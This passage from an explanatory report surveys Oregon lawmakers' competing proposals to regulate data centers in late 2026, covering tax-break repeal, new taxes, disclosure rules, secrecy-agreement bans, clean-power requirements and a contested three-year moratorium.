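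Building trade unions oppose tougher restrictions because data centers provide construction work, Megaw reported. In Washington County, two business groups opposed even Hillsboro's 120-day pause, so they are unlikely to support a three-year one. The moratorium also creates a problem for Democrats that ending tax breaks does not, because it would directly take work from building trades members. The state's largest teachers' union, by contrast, is already in court to stop some of the tax breaks.

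### The rival bills and where lawmakers agree

By late November, more than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, had drafted or supported plans to regulate data centers. Representative Willy Chotzen of Portland was coordinating the proposals in the House. The Portland Focal described several types:

| Type of bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Tax breaks | Make data centers ineligible for local property tax breaks |
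| New taxes | Tax equipment purchases, or energy and water use |
| Disclosure | Require data centers to report their water and power use |
| Secrecy agreements | End nondisclosure agreements for projects still in planning |
| Power supply | Require clean energy, with batteries for backup instead of diesel generators |
| Household energy | Expand a program in which data centers pay fees to support home efficiency and rooftop solar |

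Lawmakers agreed most on ending the tax breaks, which would go further than the advisers' proposal to halve them. They would still have to decide whether to end only future exemptions or try to reduce existing ones. They would also need to include the Strategic Investment Program, which the tax-break moratorium did not cover.

The timing of a tax-break bill should be less of a problem than it was in the spring. Oregon's constitution doesn't allow lawmakers to declare an emergency for tax laws, so a 2027 law couldn't take effect until 90 days after the session. The current halt on new enterprise zone exemptions also lasts until then. If the legislature passes a permanent ban in 2027, companies should have little or no time to apply between the halt and the ban.

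Taxes on equipment or energy would affect Hillsboro differently because they could reach companies that already have property tax exemptions. A company with an agreement running into the 2040s would still pay when it bought servers or used electricity. Representative Lamar Wise of Portland, who was preparing his own plan, said, "I think we need to tax the crap out of data centers." But Oregon's constitution requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber to raise revenue, so new taxes would probably be harder to pass than most of the other bills.

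Disclosure rules should be easier to pass. A 2025 bill in the Oregon Legislature proposed that data centers report their water and electricity use quarterly and that the state publish summaries. The industry long resisted such rules but has signaled that it can accept disclosure, according to The Portland Focal.

A ban on secrecy agreements has support from lawmakers and the governor's advisers, but a ban alone wouldn't have let Hillsboro residents find out which companies were seeking tax breaks in the spring. Lawmakers would also have to change the state law that keeps companies' names out of the public notices.

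Companies may fight the clean power and battery requirements harder, since these could change how they design and run each site. A state battery requirement could also conflict with local limits on battery storage, such as Hillsboro's, so the law might need to override those limits or exempt backup systems from them.

The Portland Focal reported on 29 November that the three-year moratorium appeared to have little traction by comparison. One reason was the fear that projects would move to other states. The governor hadn't endorsed it, her advisers hadn't considered it, and it would stop construction work that some unions wanted to protect. Lawmakers could also support several of the other bills without defending a complete halt. The two-thirds of voters who favored a "temporary halt" in the poll may not all have had three years in mind, so the poll doesn't remove these obstacles.

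The plan's supporters have some reason to persist, because legislators' views have changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, Golden tried and failed to exclude data centers from the state's property tax incentives. "It was a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago," he told Baumhardt in August. By November, ending those tax breaks was the idea lawmakers agreed on most.
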